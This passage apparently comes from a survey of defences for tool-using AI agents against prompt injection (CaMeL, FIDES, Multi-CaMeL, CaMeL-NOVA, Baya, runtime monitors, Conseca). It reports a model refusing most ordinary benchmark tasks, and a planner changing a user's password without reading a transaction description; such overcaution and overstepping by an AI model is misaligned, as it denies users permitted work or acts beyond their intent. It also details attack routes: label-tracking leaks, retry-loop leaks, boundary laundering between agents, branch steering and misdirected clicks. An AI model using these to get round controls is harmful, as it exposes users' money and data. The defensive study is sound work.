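The stranger should learn nothing about the user's balance. If the program sent the email inside the first `if`, CaMeL would block it, because the decision to send would depend on a secret. When the balance is high, the program sets `small` to false and CaMeL labels it secret. The program then skips `rich = False`. Since CaMeL updates a label only when it runs an assignment, `rich` keeps its public label and the email goes out. When the balance is low, `rich` becomes false and the program sends no email, so the stranger learns whether the balance is high.

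An attacker cannot insert this code through an email, because the planner never reads the email. But the planner might write something similar by accident, and then the labels would give false assurance.

The other gap is outside the interpreter, where CaMeL retries failed programs. The labels do not cover this retry loop. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit of it, and enough attempts can reveal all of it.

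Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents that tracks labels through every operation, and they proved its security properties in the proof-checking language Lean. An agent written in it, with its checks always on, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its policies off. It resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. So the drop in completed banking tasks when CaMeL's policies are on isn't an unavoidable result of tracking labels.

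### FIDES and planning one step at a time

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, uses labels without a program. Its planner chooses each tool call after seeing the result of the previous one, as in ReAct. People decide at the start how much to trust each source of data, who may read that data, and what each tool requires.

In the simplest version, data is labeled either trusted or untrusted. The planner's context also has a label, which starts as trusted because the context contains only the user's request and the system's own instructions. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each part's label with the context's label. It shows the planner the parts that would leave the context trusted and hides the rest in variables. For example, the planner might see the dates and verified senders in a list of emails, but not the subjects or text.

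The planner can do three things with a hidden variable. It can pass the variable to a tool unread, have a quarantined model extract something from it into another variable, or inspect it, which puts the contents into the planner's own context. If the contents are untrusted, the context is untrusted from then on.

FIDES then applies two main kinds of policy. For a consequential action, such as a payment, the planner must have made the decision in a trusted context. For an action that sends data out, every recipient must be permitted to read the data. FIDES may require either condition or both, depending on the tool.

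Suppose the electrician's email says only that the bill is attached. The planner can have the quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the message states an amount, and inspect the answer. If the answer is no, the planner opens the attachment. In CaMeL, the planner would have to write a branch for this case before the agent opened the mailbox.

A yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email is still untrusted, but it can hardly contain an instruction. FIDES therefore records each value's type in its label, so that a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer where it would refuse free text. An attacker can still choose the answer and so influence which step comes next, which is known as branch steering. Garby and colleagues object that such exceptions are hard to audit, because a harmless answer and a deliberate leak look the same in the record of a run. Costa and colleagues left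 these typed answers out of their main evaluation because few AgentDojo tasks needed them.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and compared it with an ordinary agent and with an agent that hides untrusted results and cannot inspect them. The completion rates below are averages across the benchmark's four suites when no attack was present. The attack counts leave out cases that the researchers inspected and judged not to be real successes.

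| Agent | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on | Successful attacks, policies off | Successful attacks, policies on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent | 84.3% | 41.9% | 152 | 0 |
| Hidden results, no inspection | 46.5% | 45.9% | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 60.6% | 50.0% | 21 | 0 |

The policies stop the attacks whichever agent they are applied to, and FIDES adds a way to finish more tasks under them. The ordinary agent loses half its completed tasks when the policies are on, because it reads everything and its context soon becomes untrusted. FIDES loses much less, though it completes fewer tasks without the policies because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, and no policies, FIDES came within 6.3 percentage points of the ordinary agent.

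The zeros in the last column do not cover every kind of harm. By AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks succeeded against FIDES with policies on. Costa and colleagues exclude some cases, including attacks that altered text without changing the agent's course of action or leaking anything. The policies in this evaluation also did not check whether a tool's arguments were trusted, so FIDES would have allowed the payment to the electrician, but also a payment to the stranger's account if the quarantined model had picked out the wrong number. A stricter policy could require trusted arguments, but it would then block payment of the real bill, as CaMeL does.

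Some failures came from the planner's own choices. In one Slack task, it requested a list of channels although the user had already named the channel, which needlessly made its context less trusted. A banking task asked the agent to change the user's password if a transaction looked suspicious. The planner could see the amounts and dates, but the descriptions were hidden. It treated a large transaction as suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. No policy blocked the change, because the context was still trusted, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

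In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce such mistakes by telling the planner about the labels and policies. Their agent, Prudentia, runs on top of FIDES and must explain why it needs to see a hidden value and what it will do next. With o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. An ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3% without approval. Prudentia and FIDES had the same policies, so the improvement came from better planning around them.

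### Agents that call other agents

Both CaMeL and FIDES trust the user's request. That becomes a problem when one agent gives tasks to another, because the second agent treats the first as its user. If the first agent copies text from an email into its instructions for the second, the second agent's planner treats that text as part of a trusted request.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, all running CaMeL. One coordinated the work, another searched a database, and the third sent notifications. The user asked for a summary of some job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the information to an outside address.

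The first two agents behaved correctly. Their planners never saw the database contents and wrote the same programs with or without the attack. But the coordinator's program inserted the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent's planner read the whole sentence, including the instruction planted in the summary, and wrote a program that sent the information to both Julie and the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

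Running CaMeL on each agent still stops some attacks on the group. In another set-up, an attack used public data to try to make a database agent open a private database. It failed in all five trials because it required the database agent's own planner to change its program. But Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that protecting agents one by one cannot be enough in general. If a group has at least two agents and any tool that returns untrusted data, and agents are free to use tool results in their instructions to each other, some user request will let that data shape another agent's program.

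Multi-CaMeL splits each request that one agent sends another into a message and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planner reads the message, which contains the instructions. It sees only the names of the variables, which contain the data, and their values are fetched by its program when the program runs. For example, a coordinator would send a banking agent the message "pay the amount to the account" and put the electrician's figures in the variables.

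The interpreter enforces the split by blocking any message that depends on tool output. It also keeps the labels attached to the variables so the receiving agent can apply policies to them. Each agent's program then depends only on trusted instructions. Together, the programs form one plan that outside data cannot extend, although the data may still influence which existing branch runs.

To measure the effect, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the tools in each AgentDojo suite among two to four agents and added a coordinator. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models in each configuration:

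| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

Running CaMeL on each agent stopped nearly all the attacks that had succeeded without it. Nine attacks still succeeded in 4,745 runs, all involving boundary laundering, and Multi-CaMeL stopped those. The benchmark is less informative about the newest models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without added defenses, but the attacks may just have been too weak for it. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even with no attack present, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

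All these runs used CaMeL without policies, so the results cover attacks that change what the agents do, but not whether policies would catch a false account number. Multi-CaMeL also inherits the gap in label tracking that Garby and colleagues found, which matters more here because the interpreter relies on labels to keep outside text out of messages between agents. It avoids the leak through the retry loop because it does not retry failed programs.

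Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how CaMeL and Multi-CaMeL affect task completion on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for a coordinator and four specialised agents. They used 112 tasks, after excluding 29 that lacked the necessary data. Running CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most of the loss therefore comes from CaMeL itself, and better planners reduce it but do not eliminate it.

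Most of the failures happened because the planner had committed to a program before seeing the data. Sometimes a tool's result showed that the task needed another step, which an ordinary agent could have added but a CaMeL agent could not. In several other runs, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or nearby dates instead. The coordinator's program had no branch for that case, so it continued with the wrong data.

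## Writing every branch in advance for websites and screens

A careful planner could have written a branch for the missing machine data, because the maintenance agents' tools had names and documented outputs. Many tasks have no such tools. If the electrician's customer pays through the bank's website, the agent may have to look at the screen and move a mouse, as a person does. A planner that commits to a plan before seeing the screen must include a branch for whatever might appear on it.

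### Why a click declares so little

The call `send_money(account, amount)` means the same thing every time, but the effect of `click(640, 412)` depends on the page. Piet and colleagues point out that a click at the same coordinates can open a product page, submit a purchase or delete an item. A checker could easily confirm that an agent's clicks match the coordinates in a plan, but the match would show almost nothing about what the agent had done.

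The planner cannot supply the coordinates because it has no information about where the bank's buttons are. It has to write a description, such as "the button that confirms the payment", and a second model that reads the screen finds the button during the run. If hostile content misleads that model, the click lands in the wrong place even though the program hasn't changed.

CaMeL's policies are also less useful when an agent acts by clicking. A policy for `send_money` can inspect the payee and the amount because both are arguments of the call, but a click's arguments are two screen coordinates, which reveal neither. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) left the policies out for this reason when they adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen.

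The number of situations to plan for also grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no unknowns, such as whether a browser is open, whether the user is logged in and whether a cookie notice covers the page, allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The planner doesn't need 1,024 plans, because some differences stop mattering once the program has dealt with them. For example, the program can dismiss a cookie notice with one `if` and carry on as if the notice had never appeared. Differences that change the rest of the task add more branches. If each of six steps can lead to three screens, and each screen needs its own continuation, the plan has 3⁶ = 729 endings.

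### What planning theory says about contingencies

Researchers in automated planning have worked out how hard such problems are in the worst case. Rintanen (2004) settled the case closest to this one in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*. In that paper, a planning problem consists of yes-or-no facts about the world, the possible starting situations, the available actions, a goal, and a specification of which facts the plan can observe while it runs. The question is whether any plan is certain to reach the goal.

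Complexity classes group problems by the time or memory that an algorithm needs as the description of the problem gets longer. If the description has length n, the relevant classes are:

| Class | What an algorithm may use | Planning problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PSPACE | Memory that grows like a fixed power of n, such as n² | One known starting situation and predictable actions, so a single sequence is enough |
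| EXP | Time that grows like 2 to a power of n | Unpredictable actions, with every fact observable |
| EXPSPACE | Memory that grows like 2 to a power of n | Unpredictable actions, with nothing observable |
| 2-EXP | Time that grows like 2 to the power of an EXP bound | Unpredictable actions, with some facts observable |

Each planning problem is "complete" for its class, meaning it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it. The 2-EXP result, new in 2004, applies to a planner that cannot see the screen but can write checks into its program to use during the run.

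Branching accounts for part of the difficulty. At each point the planner needs only one action that works, but it needs a continuation for every result that action might have. Partial observation adds to this, because the agent often can't tell which situation it is in, so the plan must work for a whole set of them. With n facts there are 2ⁿ situations and 2^(2ⁿ) sets of situations. Five facts give 32 situations but more than four billion sets. Rintanen shows that if the actions are predictable, the partly observable problem drops to EXPSPACE.

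These are worst-case results for plans that must be certain to succeed. In a later tutorial, *Computational Complexity in Automated Planning and Scheduling*, Rintanen (2016) explains that real planning is often feasible because the plans are fairly short and good rules of thumb exist for finding them. Rintanen also notes that if an agent must guarantee success, choosing only its next action is just as hard as finding a complete plan, because a suitable first action exists exactly when a complete plan exists.

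A ReAct agent does not need every branch written in advance because it guarantees nothing. It responds to whatever appears and sometimes gets stuck. A fixed plan can also accept some failures by covering only the likely situations, and still guarantee that outside data cannot add a step.

### Observe, verify, act

Foerster and colleagues built such a system, CaMeL-NOVA. As in CaMeL, the planner writes a complete program before the run and never sees the screen. The quarantined model is a vision model that reads screenshots. Foerster and colleagues instruct the planner to organise the program around a repeated routine. The program gathers a description of the screen, checks it against a prediction, and only then clicks or types.

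A simplified fragment for the electrician's payment might be:

```python
screen = describe_screen("Which page of the bank's website is open?")
if verify(screen, "The account overview is visible") == "OK":
    button = find("the button that starts a new payment")
    if button is not None:
        click(button)
elif verify(screen, "A login page is visible") == "OK":
    stop("The user has to log in first")
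```

The check is a call to a quarantined model with a fixed prompt. The model compares the description with the prediction and returns "OK", "FAIL" or "UNKNOWN". The interpreter uses the result to choose a branch that the planner has already written.

Some routines come up in almost every task, such as dismissing a cookie notice, finding out whether a browser is open or recovering from a click that did nothing. Foerster and colleagues put advice on these into the planner's instructions, so that it could concentrate on the particular request. They compared the resulting plans with those from a version without this guidance and with CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo:

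| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Screen tasks, no guidance | Screen tasks, CaMeL-NOVA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a quarantined model's answer | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

About half of the calls in a CaMeL-NOVA plan do not execute in a given run, because they belong to fallbacks the agent does not need. The extra branches were still worth writing, since the system, given three attempts at each of 60 tasks, solved 35 with the guidance and 11 without it. But Foerster and colleagues developed the guidance by studying successful plans on OSWorld, the benchmark they then used for testing, so it may suit those tasks better than others.

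A planner that can't see the screen can still misread a request. In one OSWorld task, the request is "Browse the natural products database", and the browser is already open at drugs.com. The right page is a few clicks away, under a list of drug categories. But the planner isn't shown which site is open, and its training covered several scientific databases of natural products. A plan by Gemini 3 Pro had few fallbacks and searched for one of those databases instead. A better plan by GPT-5 first checked whether a website was already open and, if so, tried that site's search box. An agent that could see the screen could have started on drugs.com right away.

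### How many tasks the long plans complete

OSWorld tests agents on desktop programs, including a browser, a spreadsheet and an email client. Foerster and colleagues first ran three models without a defence, allowing each 15 steps per task. They then tested CaMeL-NOVA on the tasks each model had solved. They list GPT-5 as the planner in their cost figures. The models below read the screen.

| Vision model | Tasks tested | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of five attempts |
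| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (41.7%) | 39 (65.0%) |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (28.9%) | 48 (63.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28.4%) | 62 (56.9%) |

The study reports a headline figure of up to 57% of frontier models' performance for CaMeL-NOVA. This is the 62 of 109 tasks in the last column, where a task counts as solved if any of five attempts worked. With one attempt, the figure is 28.4%. This probably overstates the loss a little, because Claude had solved all 109 tasks in one undefended run and would probably fail some of them if it tried again.

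An agent can match its best-of-five score in practice only if something can recognise the successful attempt. OSWorld's scoring program does this afterwards, but a user paying a bill has no such program, and five attempts might mean five payments. Foerster and colleagues point out that the planner could write several plans in parallel, since none depends on another failing, and that a selector, which they did not build, could choose among them before anything runs.

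The study also reports a gain of up to 19% for small open models, based on a similar comparison. UI-TARS did better under CaMeL-NOVA with three attempts than alone with one. With one attempt each, the defended agent solved 51 of OSWorld's 339 automatically gradable tasks and the undefended agent solved 60.

The planner mattered more than the vision model. On the same 60 tasks, the three vision models scored within 3.3 percentage points of one another after five attempts. Foerster and colleagues also compared nine planners on 17 tasks, with UI-TARS reading the screen. GPT-5 solved 12 within five attempts, Grok-4 solved 10, and none of the other seven solved more than 6. Weaker planners left out fallbacks, and some wrote nearly the same plan each time, so more attempts helped them little. All these models date from 2025, and a better planner would probably omit fewer branches.

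Foerster and colleagues also adapted FIDES to plan one step at a time. The planner sees the answers to yes-or-no checks before choosing its next action. Enough answers could reveal everything on the screen, so the system limits how many calls the planner may make and how often it may reuse one result. On the 60 UI-TARS tasks, this version solved 20 in one attempt and 40 within five, about the same as the complete plans. But it called the planner again at every step with the whole history, and used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, compared with 1.88 times as many for CaMeL-NOVA. For 17 tasks, the paid models cost $76.07 with the adapted FIDES and $5.40 with CaMeL-NOVA.

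### Steering a plan down its own branches

A plan with 24 branches that depend on a model's reading of the screen gives an attacker 24 places to interfere. In branch steering, false data on the screen makes a check give the wrong answer, and the program takes a branch that the planner wrote for some other situation. False data can also mislead the search for a button. Foerster and colleagues set out what an attacker could achieve in these ways:

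| Attacker's aim | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Make the task fail | One misled search for something on the screen |
| Send the agent to another website | One misled search, on a page where the attacker can place content |
| Divert a payment | A plan that already includes a payment, at least two false answers that fit together, and a user who is logged in |
| Leak private data | A plan that already reads data and later sends something, with both steps misled |
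| Add an operation that the plan lacks | Impossible |

Most plans contain no payment, so money usually can't be diverted. The electrician's bill is an exception because the user asked for a payment.

The guarantee in the last row is also weaker than it might seem. Control-flow integrity covers the operations in the plan, which on a screen are clicks and keystrokes. The attacker cannot add a click, but can change where a planned click lands. Suppose the plan includes a click to dismiss a notice, and the vision model returns the position of a "Buy now" button instead. The program runs exactly as written, but the user buys something that was not in the plan.

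Foerster and colleagues tested two defences. The first used a second model to compare the vision model's answer with the page's underlying structure. It caught six of ten simulated attacks and raised false alarms on four of 17 harmless tasks. The second added an independent model that examined the screenshot. Tested against a different attack, it caught five of ten simulated attempts and raised false alarms on three of the 17 harmless tasks. Another attack got past even the stricter defence.

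Both defences have the same weaknesses. Whoever supplies part of a page may also control the structure behind it, so the two can agree and both be false. A convincing imitation differs very little from the real thing, so a checker strict enough to reject it will also reject some genuine notices, which caused nearly all the false alarms. The checkers are also models, so an attacker who can predict their criteria can try to meet them. With the stricter defence, the agent used 6.57 times as many tokens as it did undefended. Asking only for a button, instead of anything that matched a description, stopped some attempts, and Foerster and colleagues suggest such narrower queries for future defences.

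### Replacing clicks with named operations

Piet and colleagues propose that web agents plan with named operations instead of clicks. Each website would have an interface of operations with known effects, such as searching the catalogue or adding an item to the basket. A single search that returns every matching product would replace a series of pages, buttons and notices. The length of the program would then depend on the logic of the task rather than on how many states the pages can be in. In their analysis of the WebArena benchmark, no task needed instructions from the site itself if every site had a complete interface.

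Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, built an agent called Baya on this idea. Every operation f in its interface has a contract with four parts:

C(f) = (Σ, P, Q, E)

Their own example is a product search. For a bank's website, the contract for a payment might be:

| Part | For a payment |
| --- | --- |
| Type signature, Σ | Takes an account number and an amount, and returns a receipt |
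| Preconditions, P | The user is logged in, and the amount is above zero |
| Results and side effects, Q | Moves the money once and changes the balance |
| Errors, E | Insufficient funds, unknown account, expired session |

The code behind an operation may send a request directly to the website's server or control a browser and make the necessary clicks. Either way, trusted code determines what the operation does, so the planner doesn't need the page layout and no vision model has to find a button.

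A coding agent receives the user's request, searches a catalogue of the operations, and writes a Python program and a set of tests. It works in a sandbox without internet access, so the tests use simulated responses from the website. They check, for instance, that the program reports an error when a request fails instead of treating the failure as an answer. A separate process with the user's credentials then runs the program on the live site.

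The program can include a call to a quarantined model, for example to decide which reviews complain that headphones are too small. Chow and colleagues analysed 627 programs, of which only 13 included such a call and 11 used it. In the other 616 runs, no language model read the website's content.

An earlier version of Baya wrote a structured list of calls, with their order, parameters and conditions, which a fixed engine then carried out. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, that version completed an average of 66.9% of tasks across four websites, compared with 82.4% for the version that writes Python. The difference was greatest on the two shopping sites, where tasks often involve going through many pages of records, filtering them and building complicated requests. Both versions fix everything in advance, but a Python program can express more of what a task might need.

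### Repairing a program without reading the page

Tests with simulated responses can't reveal a rule that nobody wrote down. In an example from Chow and colleagues, the documentation for a wishlist operation calls the quantity optional, but the live site returns an error if the program leaves it out. Baya can then send the program back to the coding agent for repair, up to three times per task.

The coding agent receives its previous program and a restricted error message. The message may report a missing field, an invalid filter or an expired login, but it may not contain a review, a username, a product description or any other content from the site. The system passes on only diagnostics generated by the trusted interface, and doesn't try to judge whether a piece of text looks safe.

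The protection therefore depends on how well the interface is written. If an operation repeated a user's comment in its error message, the comment would reach the coding agent just before the agent rewrote the program. Chow and colleagues treat such an operation as a breach of its contract, which they don't try to defend against. Garby and colleagues' objection to retries in CaMeL also partly applies here, because an attacker's data may determine whether a program fails. But Baya allows only three repairs, and under the contract the attacker doesn't choose the error message's wording.

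A repair can correct how the program uses an operation, but it can't add an operation that the interface lacks. Repair also requires a visible failure, so a program that finishes with the wrong answer goes unrepaired.

### What Baya gained and where

Chow and colleagues tested Baya on 581 tasks from WebArena Verified, a corrected version of WebArena. The tasks involve a software-development site, a shop, the shop's administration pages and a discussion forum. Averaged over three models, Baya completed 77.8% of them. A reactive agent that had the same interface and could also use a browser completed 66.7%, and one with only the browser completed 55.1%.

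That a more restricted agent should complete more tasks is surprising, and the average conceals large differences. The published percentages for Baya and the reactive agent with the same interface correspond to these counts:

| Model | Forum, 106 tasks: Baya | Forum: reactive | Other three sites, 475 tasks: Baya | Other three sites: reactive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89 | 41 | 387 | 302 |
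| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92 | 45 | 364 | 366 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 88 | 46 | 335 | 363 |

Baya was far ahead on the forum with every model. On the other sites, it was well ahead with Claude, level with Gemini and behind with GPT-5.6 Luna. Some shopping tasks are easier on the page. A customer can reorder an item by clicking "Reorder", but Baya's program has to find the old order, create a basket, add the item, fill in the delivery and billing details and submit the order.

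Baya also ran each model inside a full coding tool, such as Claude Code, with tests and repairs, while the reactive agents called the models directly and had at most 30 steps. Some of Baya's advantage may therefore come from the coding tool rather than from the timing of the plan. Even so, the results are good evidence that planning first need not greatly reduce the number of tasks completed when the operations have clear meanings.

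To test security, Chow and colleagues ran 84 attacks from WASP, a benchmark of injections against web agents, on the software-development site and the forum. They replaced GPT-5.6 Luna with DeepSeek-V4-Flash for these trials. No attack made Baya take a step towards the attacker's goal. The reactive agent with the same interface took such a step in 16.2% of attacks on average, and the one with only a browser did so in 25.5%. The only attacks to reach their final goal were on the forum against the reactive agent with the interface, using DeepSeek, where 5.6% succeeded.

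Baya's zero is expected from its design. The reactive agent's 16.2% is more informative, because it shows that a trusted interface does not protect an agent that still chooses each call after reading the results of the last one. But Baya sometimes completed fewer of the user's tasks in these trials. With Claude on the forum, it completed 61.1%, while the reactive agent with the interface completed 91.7% and also resisted every attack.

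Baya took an average of 327 seconds per task, nearly four times the 87 seconds of the reactive agent with the interface. It also cost about twice as much, at $0.70. Most of the extra time goes into writing and testing the program. Users who make similar requests could share a program and avoid some of that work.

### Who builds the interface

Chow and colleagues built the interfaces by hand, and their time and cost figures exclude this work. The forum offers only 16 operations to outside programs, enough for a third of its tasks, so they had to write browser routines for actions such as voting. The software-development site offers 1,028, but some functions are available only through its web pages. Other operations had misleading documentation. The shop's documentation, for example, lists size and colour as optional, but the shop rejects clothing orders that omit them.

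Piet and colleagues hope that websites will eventually publish such interfaces themselves. Until then, agent developers would have to build one for each site and update it whenever the site changes. A language model could do much of this by exploring the site, but it would then read the site's comments and advertisements. An instruction injected there could make it write an operation that appears to fetch reviews but also sends data elsewhere. Every later program that used the operation would be compromised, even if its planner had read nothing hostile. Piet and colleagues therefore want developers to write the operations by hand or validate them before they are used. Validation could include human review and automatic checks that an operation does only what its contract states.

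A compiled program also handles small surprises less well. If the user asks for "furnture", the program may search for exactly that, find nothing and stop, while a reactive agent would probably notice the mistake and search again. Piet and colleagues still prefer reactive agents for sites that change often, for tasks that require exploration and for work across many sites. Chow and colleagues left out the benchmark's 31 multi-site tasks. Baya can't carry out a request like "find the email from my boss and do whatever it says", because the steps are in the email.

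For the electrician's bill, an interface like Baya's would make the payment a single named operation with an account and an amount, so a checker could again compare the amount with a limit before the money moved. The checker still would not know from the interface whose account it was, and Chow and colleagues do not aim for the design to prevent outcome manipulation or false information.

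## Declaring limits instead of steps

CaMeL and Baya both commit the agent to a program before it has read anything. The alternative is to fix only the limits the agent has to stay within and let it choose each step as it goes, as a ReAct agent does. If the electrician's newest email is an appointment reminder, the agent can open the next one without anyone having written a branch for that case. But the checker then has to evaluate each call without a plan that specifies which calls should follow it.

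### Three policies for the electrician's bill

The loosest policy worth having is a list of tools:

```
allow read_mail
allow send_money
allow send_mail
```

A tighter policy limits the arguments as well. The address comes from the user's contacts:

```
allow read_mail
allow send_money when amount <= 300 and this is the first payment
allow send_mail  when recipient == "office@electrician.example"
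```

A tighter one still adds a rule about where the account number may come from:

```
allow read_mail
allow send_money when amount <= 300 and this is the first payment
                 and account came from a message sent by the electrician
allow send_mail  when recipient == "office@electrician.example"
```

Somebody could write any of these before the agent opens the inbox. They differ in what they let through:

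| What the agent tries to do | Tool list | With limits | With limits and sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete a file | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Forward ten emails to the stranger | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Pay 250 euros into the stranger's account | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Pay a false account number sent from the electrician's own hacked mailbox | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
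| Pay a genuine bill of 340 euros | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Pay a genuine bill sent by the electrician's bookkeeper | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

Each tightening stops another attack and also blocks another honest payment.

Without the condition "this is the first payment", the agent could make ten payments of 290 euros and every one would pass.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it sees each step of a run just before it happens and can do nothing except stop the run. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are policies whose violations always show in a finite stretch of history. Let x be a run, x[..i] its first i steps, and P the set of acceptable runs. P is a safety property if

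x ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that x[..i]y ∉ P for every continuation y

Every run that breaks a limit contains a step after which nothing can make the run good again. For example, if the limit is "Never pay more than 300 euros" and the agent pays 3,000 euros, no later step can change that. A monitor can stop the run just before the payment.

A monitor cannot enforce "finish the task." An agent asked to make a payment might read mail for an hour without paying, but it could still pay at the next step, so no step makes the failure permanent. A monitor that refused every unfinished run would have to stop the agent before its first step. In a similar example from Schneider, a monitor can prevent a seller from doing anything except serving a customer who has paid, but it cannot make the seller serve anyone, because the seller can just stop.

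Even some safety properties can't be enforced by stopping the agent. "Reply to the electrician within an hour" is clearly violated once the hour passes without a reply, but stopping the agent before then would not prevent the violation.

Rules against leaking information fail for another reason. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the agent would have sent if the secret had been different, but a monitor observes only the run that happens. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter policy. CaMeL, for example, blocks the note to the electrician because the amount might reveal something from the stranger's message, even if it doesn't.

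Stopping a run early never violates a policy that a monitor can enforce, so a monitor that blocks everything enforces every such policy perfectly. A low attack success rate therefore means little without the task completion rate.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, adapted this theory to agents, whose calls carry data and often cannot be undone. Ray's gate checks each call before it takes effect, and must stop every violation without ever interfering with a run that complies. Ray proves that a gate can do this for exactly those safety properties that its memory can track. A daily spending cap for each recipient qualifies, since the gate needs only a running total per recipient and day. A rule that the agent must send nothing after the user withdraws access also qualifies.

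A policy's author might also want a warning if a set of rules can never block anything. Ray shows that a program can determine whether this is true of caps and quotas, whose counters only go up. If the rules may use two counters that also go down and can be tested for zero, no program can determine this in every case.

A monitor that can alter a run can enforce more policies than one that can only refuse steps. Ray compares the gate with edit automata, an older kind of monitor that can hold actions back and insert others. If a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, an edit automaton can hold the payment until the agent sends the confirmation, then release both. Ray's gate cannot enforce this rule, because it cannot reverse a payment it has allowed, and blocking the payment would disrupt a run in which the confirmation would have followed. Letting the gate replace one call with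 another, such as a large payment with a small one, does not let it enforce more policies, although it may let more tasks finish.

However, holding calls back works poorly for agents. The agent waits for a receipt before it writes to the electrician, so a monitor that held the payment would first have to give the agent a false receipt. Writing the program in advance avoids this problem. CaMeLoT can require an email after every payment because it examines the whole program before anything runs, so it isn't one of the monitors that Schneider's theorem covers.

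### When a rule depends on meaning

"Act only for the user's purpose" has the form of a safety property, since a single step outside the purpose violates it permanently. But that step is hard to recognise, because the record of a run shows what the agent sent and to whom, but not whether it served the purpose. Ray treats such conditions as questions for an oracle, and the proof about enforcement holds only if the oracle is always right. In practice, the oracle is a person or a model, and both sometimes make mistakes.

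Ray tested how much a checker can learn from a call alone, using 123 pairs of calls based on AgentDojo tasks. The two calls in each pair had identical text, and so did the instructions behind them, but one instruction came from the user and the other from a tool's output. A checker given only the call could do no better than chance. When also given the source, a model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised call as worse 96.7% of the time, counting ties as half, but a model with 3 billion parameters did so only 56.1% of the time.

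The record can lack facts much simpler than an action's purpose, such as whether anyone approved it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) presents five general rules, each requiring approval or consent before a risky kind of action: deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or devices. On recorded AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%), but also 36 of 123 runs without an attack (29.3%). In the banking suite, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of runs without an attack.

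AgentDojo's records contain no approvals, so no action met the condition and the rules flagged every action of a risky type. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have done the same. The logic they used can express far more, including time limits and links between the arguments of different calls, but this helps only if someone records the relevant facts.

### Who writes the limits

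People can write policies by hand, as CaMeL's developers did for the money-transfer tool, but they have to know the system well. Schneider points out that a ban on sending messages after reading a file works only if its author has found every way to send a message.

Many organisations already have written policies for their staff. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that compiles these policies into checks on tool calls. The checks take microseconds and need no model while the agent runs. They rely on facts from tool results and the user's messages, not on the agent's claims, so an agent cannot pass a check just by stating that a customer qualifies for a refund. For comparison, the developers tested their own version of an earlier system, in which a model reads the whole conversation before each call that changes something. It made simulations of an airline's customer service take 74% longer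 on average.

A rule that has to suit every task cannot be tight for any one of them, so *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposed having a model write a new policy for each request. The system, Conseca, gives the model the request, the tools' documentation and whatever context the developer considers trustworthy, such as usernames, email addresses and file names, but not the contents of emails or files. For each tool, the model decides whether the agent may use it, writes patterns that the arguments must match, and gives a human-readable reason. Ordinary code then enforces the policy.

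In one example, Alice asks the agent to read her unread work emails and respond to the urgent ones. The model's policy allows emails from Alice to addresses at work.com with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbids deletion. This policy is sensible, but its recipient pattern only requires "@work.com" to appear somewhere in the address. The code enforces the pattern as written, so it would also accept eve@work.com.example.net, which belongs to a different domain.

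Tsai and Bagdasarian tried Conseca on 20 file and email tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro. These are averages over five trials:

| Policy | Tasks completed, of 20 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |
| Fixed: no changes to anything | 0.0 |

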